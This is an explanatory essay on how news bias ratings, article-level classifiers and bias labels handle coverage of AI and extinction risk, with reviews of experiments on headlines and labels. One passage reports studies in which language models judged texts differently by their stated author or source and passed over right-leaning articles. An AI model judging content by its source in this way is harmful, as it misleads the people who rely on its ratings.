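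In some cases the reasoning is circular. NewsBusters exists to expose liberal bias in the media, which is presumably a large part of why MBFC rates it Right. When NewsBusters complains that chatbots prefer liberal news sources, a study that sorts outlets by rating will find that right-rated outlets worry about liberal bias in AI. That finding is correct, but it partly repeats the reason for the rating. Something similar could happen on the left. Campaigning for strict AI laws can move an outlet left on MBFC's scale, and a later study might then find that left-rated outlets favour such laws.

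An outlet's political rating can fail to describe its AI coverage, for example in articles about human extinction. Allaham and colleagues noticed politicised language in coverage of misuse and discrimination by outlets on both sides, but not in their coverage of AI safety, the category that includes extinction. The right-rated articles about extinction got that rating from the other content their outlets published.

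Averages by outlet still show what regular readers of left-rated or right-rated outlets were likely to come across, which matters for agenda setting even if no single article is slanted. They can also show change over time. A researcher could fix every outlet's rating as it stood in August 2026, so that later rating changes don't affect the result, and count articles on extinction before and after Trump's posts. If right-rated outlets cut their coverage and the others did not, that would be evidence of a party cue.

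Outlet ratings can also understate the differences between the two sides. Braghieri and colleagues measured how far apart Democrats and Republicans were in the news they read on Facebook, using an index from −1 to 1. The gap was 0.16 when they scored each article separately and 0.10 when they gave each article its outlet's average. Using outlet averages hid over a third of the gap because Democrats and Republicans chose different articles from the same newspaper.

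A better study of AI coverage would have coders read articles without the outlet's name and record each article's position on the four questions above. The researchers would look up the outlets' ratings only afterwards, then report how often the rating predicted the position instead of assuming that it did. They should also repeat the analysis leaving out each large outlet in turn, because a few websites supplied most of the right-rated articles in the American sample.

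### Software that scores single articles

The alternative to using an outlet's rating is to rate each article on its own text. People are too slow to do this for a whole day's news, so developers use language models. They either train the models on articles that people have already scored or give them instructions in plain language.

Baly and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to sort articles into left, centre and right, but it apparently learned to recognise each outlet's style and recall its label. It was right 79.8 percent of the time on articles from outlets it had seen in training, but only 36.8 percent of the time on articles from new outlets. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 41.7 percent. In a separate test, BERT correctly picked an article's outlet from 73 in about 80 percent of cases, even though the researchers had removed the names of authors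 and publications.

To discourage this, the researchers trained the model on sets of three articles. The first two had the same leaning but came from different outlets, and the third came from the same outlet as the first but had a different leaning. The model had to learn to treat the first two as more alike. Accuracy on new outlets rose to 51.4 percent, and to 72 percent when the researchers added the Twitter bios of each outlet's followers. Those bios alone, without any article, gave 62.7 percent, so the best "article-level" result depended heavily on information about the outlet's audience.

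Newer models do better. Braghieri and colleagues trained their model on 3,033 articles that two experts and a research assistant had scored from −3 to 3, then tested it on 726 others. Training raised the rank correlation with the human scores from 0.50 to 0.71. On a small set of articles that Ad Fontes Media had also scored, the correlation was 0.83. These are good results for political news from 2019, but they are weak evidence of how well such a model would score articles about AI in 2026. Its training articles would have included few in which senators argued about superintelligence and none in which a president called the danger a hoax.

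A model can rate bias from instructions in plain words, without thousands of scored examples. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) gives one such prompt. The model is to judge the bias "expressed by the author" and reply with a number from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), with ideology defined by the US political system. A score of 1 or −1 means a noticeable preference for one side, and 2 or −2 means a clear and consistent one.

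An article with no ideological bias gets a zero under this prompt. Baly and colleagues used "center" to mean a centrist point of view, and for Budak and colleagues a zero could mean that an article was equally harsh on both parties. So the three systems could all put an article about AI in the middle for different reasons.

These systems would have as much trouble as a human analyst in placing a column that calls for a ban on superintelligence. The prompt has no number for a column that strongly favours slowing AI down but is neither left nor right. A model might answer −1 because Sanders has proposed a ban, or 0 because the column never mentions a party. Its answer might also depend on whether its training data included the events of September 2026.

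Developers check these scores against human ones, but the checks can be small. For *AI-Powered Browsers*, one researcher reviewed the classifier's output on 25 articles and 75 summaries of them, after earlier validation on other material. Even a perfect result on 25 articles would be compatible with an error rate of up to 11 percent. Small samples are even less useful for checking rare features. Clickbait and sensationalism appeared in about 2 percent of the articles in that study, so a typical set of 25 might contain none. A classifier for the extinction frame would be similarly hard to check in an ordinary month, when few articles use that frame.

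The human scores are also an imperfect standard. Readers in Hinterreiter and colleagues' study judged whether sentences used biased wording, and their agreement was only 0.20 to 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Trained coders in Park and colleagues' study reached 0.91 on political leaning, but they had a written codebook and mostly partisan articles. Agreement on AI articles could be much lower until somebody defines left-wing and right-wing positions on AI in writing.

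The University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector avoids part of this problem by measuring more than political leaning. According to *Media Bias Detector* (2025), a language model labels individual articles from major publishers every day by subject, type (report, analysis or opinion), tone and political lean. For AI coverage, subject, type and tone may be more useful than lean. A newspaper that ran ten gloomy reports about extinction in a week would stand out by subject and tone even if every report had a neutral lean. Hinterreiter and colleagues analyze single sentences and highlight loaded wording without assigning it to a political side, which would suit a headline like "Doomsday warning!"

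But some kinds of bias are hard for any such tool to find. *The Media Bias Detector* (2025), a later paper on the same project, gives the example of false balance, in which a report looks neutral because it presents two unequal views as equals. Critics on both sides see this in AI coverage. People who think extinction is fantasy and people who think it likely will both object to a report that gives the two views equal space.

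### Whether the model knows the source

If a score changes when the outlet's name appears, it partly reflects the outlet as well as the article. Budak and colleagues tested people for this effect by showing the name to one worker and hiding it from another. Their ratings were similar, and they agreed 81 percent of the time.

Language models may be more easily swayed. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) gave models the same texts with different stated authors, such as another AI model or a person of a certain nationality. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes one of their results, in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent with no stated author to 0 percent when the author was "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would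 be expected to side with the Chinese government, so it had apparently lowered its score because the statement did not fit the speaker.

A model that rates bias could make the same kind of mistake with news. If it associates Fox News with dismissing the risk of extinction, it might treat an alarming Fox report as insincere, or score the report as right-wing because of the outlet's name. This is a guess, since Germani and Spitale did not use news outlets and asked about agreement, not political slant.

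*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested which articles models chose from left, centre and right outlets on 3,855 events from AllSides, with the sources either hidden or shown. The models tended to pass over right-leaning articles, especially when the sources were shown. Most, but not all, preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. The experiment measured only which articles the models picked, and a model that avoids an outlet could still score its articles fairly. But a company that uses such a model to rate the news has good reason to check its scores for bias.

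A simple test would show whether an outlet's name affects a model's score. The model would score the Associated Press report on Coxon three times, once with the agency's name, once with Fortune's and once with none. Hiding the name is the sensible default, but it may not be enough, because models may still recognise the outlet from its style. BERT could do this for most outlets in 2020, and today's far more capable models have probably been trained on many articles from every major newspaper.

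### AllStances

AllSides is trying to address the limits of left and right labels with AllStances, an AI tool that Henry Brechter's team was still developing when he described it to CJR in December 2025. It would present up to about ten positions on an issue, along with research data, history and precedent. AllSides is building it with tools from the Society Library, a nonprofit that maps public debates.

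This would suit AI much better than a coloured bar. A page on superintelligence could separate Sanders's permanent ban, Coxon's temporary one, Amodei's slower pace, Lennard's attention to present harms and Trump's wish to go faster, with room for several more positions. Readers would also see that two people can both fear extinction and disagree about what to do.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as a separate position. Ten positions are fewer than the 16 combinations of answers to the four questions above, so the editors or the model would have to merge some and leave others out. A list also doesn't show how many people hold each position or how good the evidence for it is, so a fringe view could look as well supported as a common one. Brechter himself wondered whether the tool should argue for "the most horrible things you can imagine". On AI, his team might have to decide whether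 to include the view that it would be fine for machines to replace humanity.

AllStances would also describe the debate rather than the individual article. A reader who learned that there are ten positions on superintelligence would still need to work out which, if any, the article supported.

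## What extinction headlines and bias labels do to readers

In experiments, headlines about extinction make readers slightly more likely to think AI could cause it, but there is little sign that readers then care less about the harms AI already causes. Labels that rate an article as left or right have mostly had little effect on what readers think of it, though they may affect which articles readers choose. Most of the evidence on these labels comes from subjects such as guns and abortion, and a brief search found no experiment that tested them on news about AI.

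### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Natasha Lennard argues that talk of extinction distracts the public. If she is right, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about present harms than people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this prediction on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

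Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short opening texts. Depending on the group, all five were about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in sensationalism. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

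The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed some of these ratings. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so the last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
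| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
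| The same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Distraction would show up as minus signs in the last six rows, and there is only one. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the result only just missed significance. Someone who believes in distraction can fairly point to it. But the third experiment had more participants and found a slight change in the opposite direction. Weighting the two results by sample size gives a drop of about 0.09 on a ten-point scale, which is very little. (This is a rough calculation, since people in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind and people in the third rated all of them.)

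In absolute terms, participants still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about the same, even though an existential catastrophe could kill everyone. Perhaps a scale that stops at 10 is too short to show the difference, or people find it hard to take the larger outcome literally.

The experiments measured opinions immediately after people read five headlines in one sitting. In September 2026 people read about extinction for weeks, and a small effect could have grown with repetition or worn off. A control group of people who had not read about extinction that day would also have been harder to find in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation than in early 2024.

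In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. This leaves open the possibility that such discussion distracts institutions, which the experiments did not test. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a newspaper has one top story, a foundation has a fixed sum to give away, and a legislative committee has a limited number of days for hearings. The headlines about Volker Türk's speech replaced one concern with another in this way, whatever readers would have felt about either, and ratings by members of the public can't measure that effect.

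Records could show whether attention to extinction displaces attention to AI's present harms. A researcher could check whether a newspaper published fewer articles on facial recognition or data centres in months when it published more on extinction, or whether a foundation cut its grants on discrimination when it began to fund work on existential risk. Legislators are harder to study because a bill can deal with both kinds of harm, and public alarm may lead them to spend time on AI that they would otherwise have spent on another subject. If so, present harms could get more attention in total but a smaller share of the attention given to AI.

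Worry also doesn't always lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction stories and their own lives. They say concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers work for organisations that include the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed, and perhaps also in finding that the established ones fail. Their conclusion fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people see nearer harms as more likely. But it dates from November 2025. Ten months later, a warning about extinction led to a Senate bill within weeks, so lawmakers can react to a warning even if it doesn't mobilise the public.

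### Two accounts of what a political label does

Companies that label the news usually hope that labels will help readers correct for slant. If labels work this way, readers who see "Left" on an article about AI will read it a little more sceptically, whatever their own politics. But readers may instead take the label as a sign of which political side the article is on, so that people on the left trust it more and people on the right trust it less or skip it.

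Both accounts start from the hostile media effect, the tendency of partisans on both sides to see the same report as biased against them. The psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper named it in 1985, after showing pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers the same television coverage of a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the coverage favoured the other. If people judge bias this badly on their own, an outside label might help them, which is the premise of the correction account. But a label might equally lead them to expect hostility from the labelled source.

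*Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions* defines the effect more narrowly, as partisans seeing bias in neutral coverage when it comes from a source on the other side. Under this definition, the effect depends on the reader knowing which side the source is on. Fox News is both the most and the least trusted source in America, depending on whom one asks, and most Americans know which side it is on, so a label adds little. They may not know this about a local newspaper or a technology website, and there a label could set off a hostile reaction.

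People also notice real slant more when it goes against them. In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* (Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues, 2022), 985 Americans each read one slanted article on gun laws or abortion, with its source hidden. Whether the article was liberal or conservative, readers from the other side found it more biased than readers from the same side did. The match between the reader's politics and the article's accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings, after allowing for other factors. It had a much stronger influence than any warning or label in the experiment.

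Participants in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Overall, they gave higher ratings to headlines that matched their politics, but people who identified with a side rated neutral headlines above those from either side. On average, neutral headlines scored 0.59 points higher than left-leaning ones and 0.42 higher than right-leaning ones. So a "Center" label might appeal to partisans more than a label for their own side.

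### Political labels and the articles they describe

Two online experiments provided one of the most direct tests of a political label. NoBias, a startup that was developing such labels, paid for both. In the first, 394 Americans read an article about John Wilkes Booth, seaweed on Florida beaches or the housing market. NoBias's software had rated all three articles as centrist, and all appeared under the name of the Quad City Times, a small Midwestern newspaper. Some readers saw no label, and others saw one calling the article left, right or centre.

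The labels did not change how biased the articles seemed, but they did affect how credible some readers found them. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the credibility of unlabeled articles 5.24 on average, and that of articles labeled right-leaning 4.64. This fits the idea that readers favor their own political side, but conservatives showed no reliable reaction to any label.

The second experiment, with 616 people, used articles that the software had rated as slanted, on subjects such as an abortion law in Louisiana. Readers saw the correct label, a false "center" label or no label. The correct label made almost no difference to the credibility of left-leaning articles, which scored 4.84 without a label and 4.86 with it, but the false label raised their score to 5.19. The right-leaning articles showed no such effect. Some of the results are probably due to chance, because there were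 many comparisons and the effects appeared in some groups but not others.

The pattern was clearer when participants predicted how they would use labels in future. Again on a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated their likelihood of choosing a centrist article at 4.99, a left-leaning one at 4.55 and a right-leaning one at 3.73. Conservatives gave 5.26 for centrist, 5.17 for right-leaning and 4.08 for left-leaning. Both groups expected to use the labels to avoid the other side, which is roughly the opposite of the labels' purpose. Participants might not act as they predicted, but those who wanted to look open-minded had a reason to answer differently. The result was also awkward for the company that paid for the study, which makes it somewhat easier to believe.

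In Spinde and colleagues' 2022 experiment, some readers saw a left-right bar based on the source's AllSides rating just after they finished the article. The bar did not make them more aware of bias, but a warning before the article did, and so did highlighted phrases with short explanations. The bar did make liberal articles seem a little more liberal and conservative ones a little more conservative, so readers had understood it. They didn't take "this source is on the left" to mean "this article is unfair", and they were right not to, since an article can have a political position and still treat the other side fairly.

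No label or warning narrowed the gap between liberal and conservative readers or meaningfully changed opinions on guns or abortion. The experiment also gives little support to the team account, because the bar did not widen the gap.

Labels may have more influence on what people choose to read. In *To label or not to label* (2018), Gao, Xiao and colleagues gave readers news articles labeled by political stance, modeled on the Wall Street Journal's "Blue Feed, Red Feed", which showed liberal and conservative posts separately. They found that the labels may strengthen selective exposure, the habit of looking for agreeable opinions, even though designers of such labels want people to explore the other side. The labels could also make fake news look more trustworthy, perhaps because readers take any official-looking mark as a sign that somebody has checked the article.

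All this suggests that researchers have often studied how labels affect people's ratings of an article when they should have studied how labels affect the choice to read it. Experiments that assign an article and ask for a rating remove that choice, so they can't detect when a label leads someone to skip an article. On Ground News, for example, a reader who sees a mostly blue bar beside a story about AI and extinction may never open it.

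### What happened to Ground News subscribers

Bram (2024), in *Beyond partisan filters*, ran an experiment with Ground News's weekly newsletter of Blindspots, which had about 115,000 subscribers in July 2021. Bram prepared two versions with different stories and randomly assigned subscribers to receive one of them. 1,234 subscribers answered questions about four issues shortly before the newsletter and again starting the day after it.

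The left had largely ignored two of the stories, one about the Biden administration's decision to turn back refugees fleeing Cuba by sea and one about its view that Covid-19 could have come from a laboratory. The right had largely ignored a Republican governor's statement that vaccine misinformation was killing people and a report on leaked Kremlin papers about Donald Trump. Each story came with a breakdown of its coverage by political side.

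Of the four stories, only the one about Cuban refugees changed any minds. Among people who received it, Republicans became more supportive of letting such refugees in, and Democrats came to see the two parties as closer on the issue. CJR partly attributes the result to Blindspots exposing people to information they might otherwise miss.

That explanation doesn't fit the Republicans. The story was a Blindspot for the left, so the Republicans who changed their minds were reading news that right-leaning outlets had already covered. Democrats had been missing the story, but it changed their view of politicians rather than their position on refugees. So none of the four stories changed a partisan's position on an issue by filling in that partisan's blindspot. Bram suggests, more convincingly, that the story surprised people because Biden had promised to admit more refugees. Some Republicans may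 also have disliked the policy because it was Biden's, which would make the story a party cue.

The Republican result is also fragile. Among the 642 people who definitely opened the newsletter, it no longer reached the usual threshold for significance. Only 222 participants were Republicans, and about half of them would have received the Cuban story. If they opened it as often as everyone else did, the result depends on fewer than 60 people. The change among Democrats was more robust.

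These subscribers had signed up to hear about news they were missing, so they were probably easier to persuade than most people. If three out of four stories had no effect on them, a Blindspot about AI would probably have little effect on the general public. But Bram's experiment can't show what the coverage breakdown contributed, because nobody received a story without it. A single issue also can't show how reading Blindspots every week for years affects someone, which is how Ground News would like people to use them.

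### Marking loaded words instead of political sides

A label can point to slant in the text without naming a political side. In *Enhancing Media Literacy*, Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed 23 sentences from American news outlets to 470 people. One group saw yellow highlighting on the sentences that trained experts considered biased, a second saw it on sentences chosen by an AI model, and a control group saw no highlighting. Everyone then rated 23 new sentences without help.

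Across both phases, people given human labels recognised biased sentences better than the control group did (d = 0.42, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations). The average person given human labels did better than about 66 percent of the control group. For AI labels, d was 0.23, which means the average person did better than about 59 percent of the control group.

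These commonly quoted figures overstate the benefit of the human labels, because the first phase scored people on their agreement with the experts, and one group could see the experts' answers. In the second phase, nobody saw labels. People who had earlier seen human labels outscored the control group by 0.25, and those who had seen AI labels outscored it by 0.21. The two kinds of label were almost equally useful as training, although the AI result was not quite statistically significant. The control group also improved, just from being asked about bias 23 times. The experiment took place in November 2021 and used RoBERTa, an early language model far behind current ones, so the gap is weak evidence about AI labels today.

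A second experiment, with 846 people, tested several ways of marking whole articles. Underlining biased phrases worked best. Marking phrases as typical of the left or the right helped people tell which of two articles was more biased overall, with 71 percent correct instead of 63. But people who had seen these markings were slightly less accurate at finding biased sentences in a later article than people who had seen none. Like the 2022 experiment, this drop suggests that political side and unfair wording are different things, and that pointing to one may distract people from the other.

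*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of bias label on 214 Americans. Each person read nine short statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, with one kind of label or none, then looked for biased words in six unlabelled statements about abortion. People who had seen no labels found about a quarter of the words the researchers considered biased. Those who had seen biased words highlighted found 37 percent, and those who had seen a gauge reading "low", "medium" or "high" bias found 38 percent.

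A left-right scale based on AllSides' outlet ratings made no significant difference. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But the group shown the scale scored barely higher on average than the group without labels, so there is little reason to suspect one. Here too, the participants' own politics mattered more than most of the labels. Liberals and conservatives were both worse at telling loaded words from neutral ones when a statement matched their views.

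Marking loaded words in AI coverage would show readers some of what a political label misses. For example, a reader might notice "admits" in Fox Business' title about Evan Hubinger's estimate. But marking words would not reveal an omission, such as the ten-year period missing from the same title.

### Reliability labels are a different thing

Some labels rate whether a source is trustworthy, whatever its politics. It is a mistake to cite experiments on these reliability labels as evidence about bias labels in general, though people often do. Researchers can check whether a reliability label is right about an article. Knight Foundation (2020), for instance, had people judge the accuracy of six true headlines and six false ones, half of which would please Republicans and half Democrats. A useful label should raise trust in the true headlines and lower it in the false ones. There is no such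 standard for a left or right label, because nobody has established how much a reader should trust an article from the left.

Reliability labels can make people less willing to share false headlines when the labels are easy to see. In *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*, Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023) asked 1,627 Americans how likely they would be to share 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants also saw the source's trustworthiness rated from one to five stars. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to share false headlines fell by 0.084 when the ratings came from professional fact-checkers and by 0.042 when they came from ordinary people. Neither kind of rating reduced willingness to share true headlines.

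However, only half of the headlines had stars, and people became more careful about the rest too. In the group with fact-checkers' ratings, willingness to share false headlines without stars fell by 0.064, about three quarters as much as for those with stars. So a large part of the benefit probably came from reminding people that accuracy matters. A political label would be poorly suited to giving that reminder and might remind people of their politics instead.

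The effect mostly disappears in ordinary use. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022), Aslett, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Americans an incentive to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that marks reliable news sources with a green shield and unreliable ones with a red shield. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the web visits of 968. After about three weeks, the extension had not measurably changed which news sites people visited, how much they trusted the media, or whether they believed popular false stories about Covid-19 and Black Lives Matter.

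One reason is that most people had little to correct. More than 65 percent of those tracked had not visited a single unreliable news site in the weeks before the experiment. Among the tenth with the worst news diets, the average reliability of what they read rose by 5.4 percent with the extension and by 8.6 percent after its free version stopped working. This is weak evidence that these readers learned something lasting, because a tenth of 968 is fewer than 100 people and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

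In *What's in a Label?* (Duncan, 2020), participants read a story about a controversial documentary in a mock news app called either Liberal Ink or Conservative Ink. They rated the story's credibility, learned that an algorithm had judged it unreliable, and rated it again. Among the 390 people in the analysis, the average credibility rating fell from 3.18 to 2.75 on a five-point scale. The drop was about the same for people who shared the app's politics and people who didn't.

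This is encouraging, but Duncan's design has a weakness. Everyone saw the negative label, so no comparison group read the same story twice without it. People who have just learned that an algorithm rated a story negatively may, when asked the same questions again, guess what answer the researcher expects. Attention was also poor. Of those who answered a question about the label afterwards, 28 percent remembered it as positive.

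Readers can overlook any kind of label. In *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility*, Peacock, Masullo and Stroud (2022) tested news labels in two experiments, including a label that explained the type of story. Readers paid little attention to the labels, which did not change how credible the stories seemed. The researchers conclude that if labels act as mental shortcuts, "they are weak ones".

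Duncan also found that people gave slightly more credibility to a story in which the app criticised its own political side, 3.25 against 3.10. The idea is that an outlet has no selfish reason to publish what hurts its allies. Since President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, a warning about extinction from a conservative outlet has gone against the president's line. A "Right" label could therefore make such a warning more convincing to everyone, which neither the correction account nor the team account predicts.

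### The experiment that is missing

Unlike the findings on extinction headlines, those on political labels don't come from research on AI, and there are reasons to doubt that they carry over. The closest the labelled material came to technology news was Musk's purchase of Twitter, which was mostly a story about a billionaire and free speech. Even without a label, Spinde and colleagues' participants could tell which side an article on guns or abortion was on, so the label added almost nothing. Many readers could not do this with an article on whether people will be able to control superintelligence. A label might then have a much larger effect because it would give them new information, which would be misleading if the article didn't take a side.

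The effect could also be smaller. A label can only prompt readers to side with their party if the parties take different sides on the issue, and in autumn 2026 most voters in both parties still wanted the government to keep AI under human control. The articles about seaweed and mortgages are in one way the best comparison, since those topics had no obvious partisan side either. The only sign of an effect for those articles was that liberals trusted them less when they had a right-leaning label.

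In a fairly simple direct test, participants would state their politics and then read one article about Hubinger's estimate, including the ten-year period, his reasons and a scientist who disagrees. The article would name no party or politician and would come from an invented local newspaper, so that nobody had an opinion of the source. For each participant, a computer would randomly label the newspaper as left, centre or right, or show no label. The table gives the results each account predicts, compared with no label.

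| Label shown | Correction account | Team account |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Everyone trusts the article less | The left trusts it more, the right less |
| Center | Everyone trusts it more | Little change on either side |
| Right | Everyone trusts it less | The right trusts it more, the left less |

If a "Right" label raised trust on both sides, that would support the idea that people believe a source more when it contradicts its allies. If trust did not change, people may have ignored the label, or they may have seen it and rightly decided that it told them little about the article. To distinguish between these, the researchers should ask people at the end which label they saw.

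Besides reporting their trust, participants should say how biased they found the article, in which direction, and how worried they are about extinction. The last question matters most for public opinion. If Republicans who saw "Left" were less worried afterwards than Republicans who saw "Center", the label would have helped, without any politician commenting, to make a factual question partisan.

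The experiment would have to be larger than most of those on political labels. If a label shifts trust by a fifth of a standard deviation, detecting the shift reliably takes about 390 people in each of two groups. Testing four versions of the page on left-leaning and right-leaning readers separately requires eight groups, or about 3,100 people. Showing that the two sides differ in their reaction by the same amount would take about twice as many. A study of that size is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people.

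Two additions to the study would be worth funding. In one, half of the participants would see a sentence under the label: "This rating describes the newspaper, not this article." If the sentence removed the label's effect, aggregators would have an inexpensive way to help readers who confuse the two. In the other, participants would first choose what to read from a page of labelled headlines, because the evidence so far suggests that labels matter more when people choose an article than when they read it. The page would include an article on extinction, with its label assigned at random, and others on sport, health and politics. The researchers could then count how many people on each political side never opened the extinction article.
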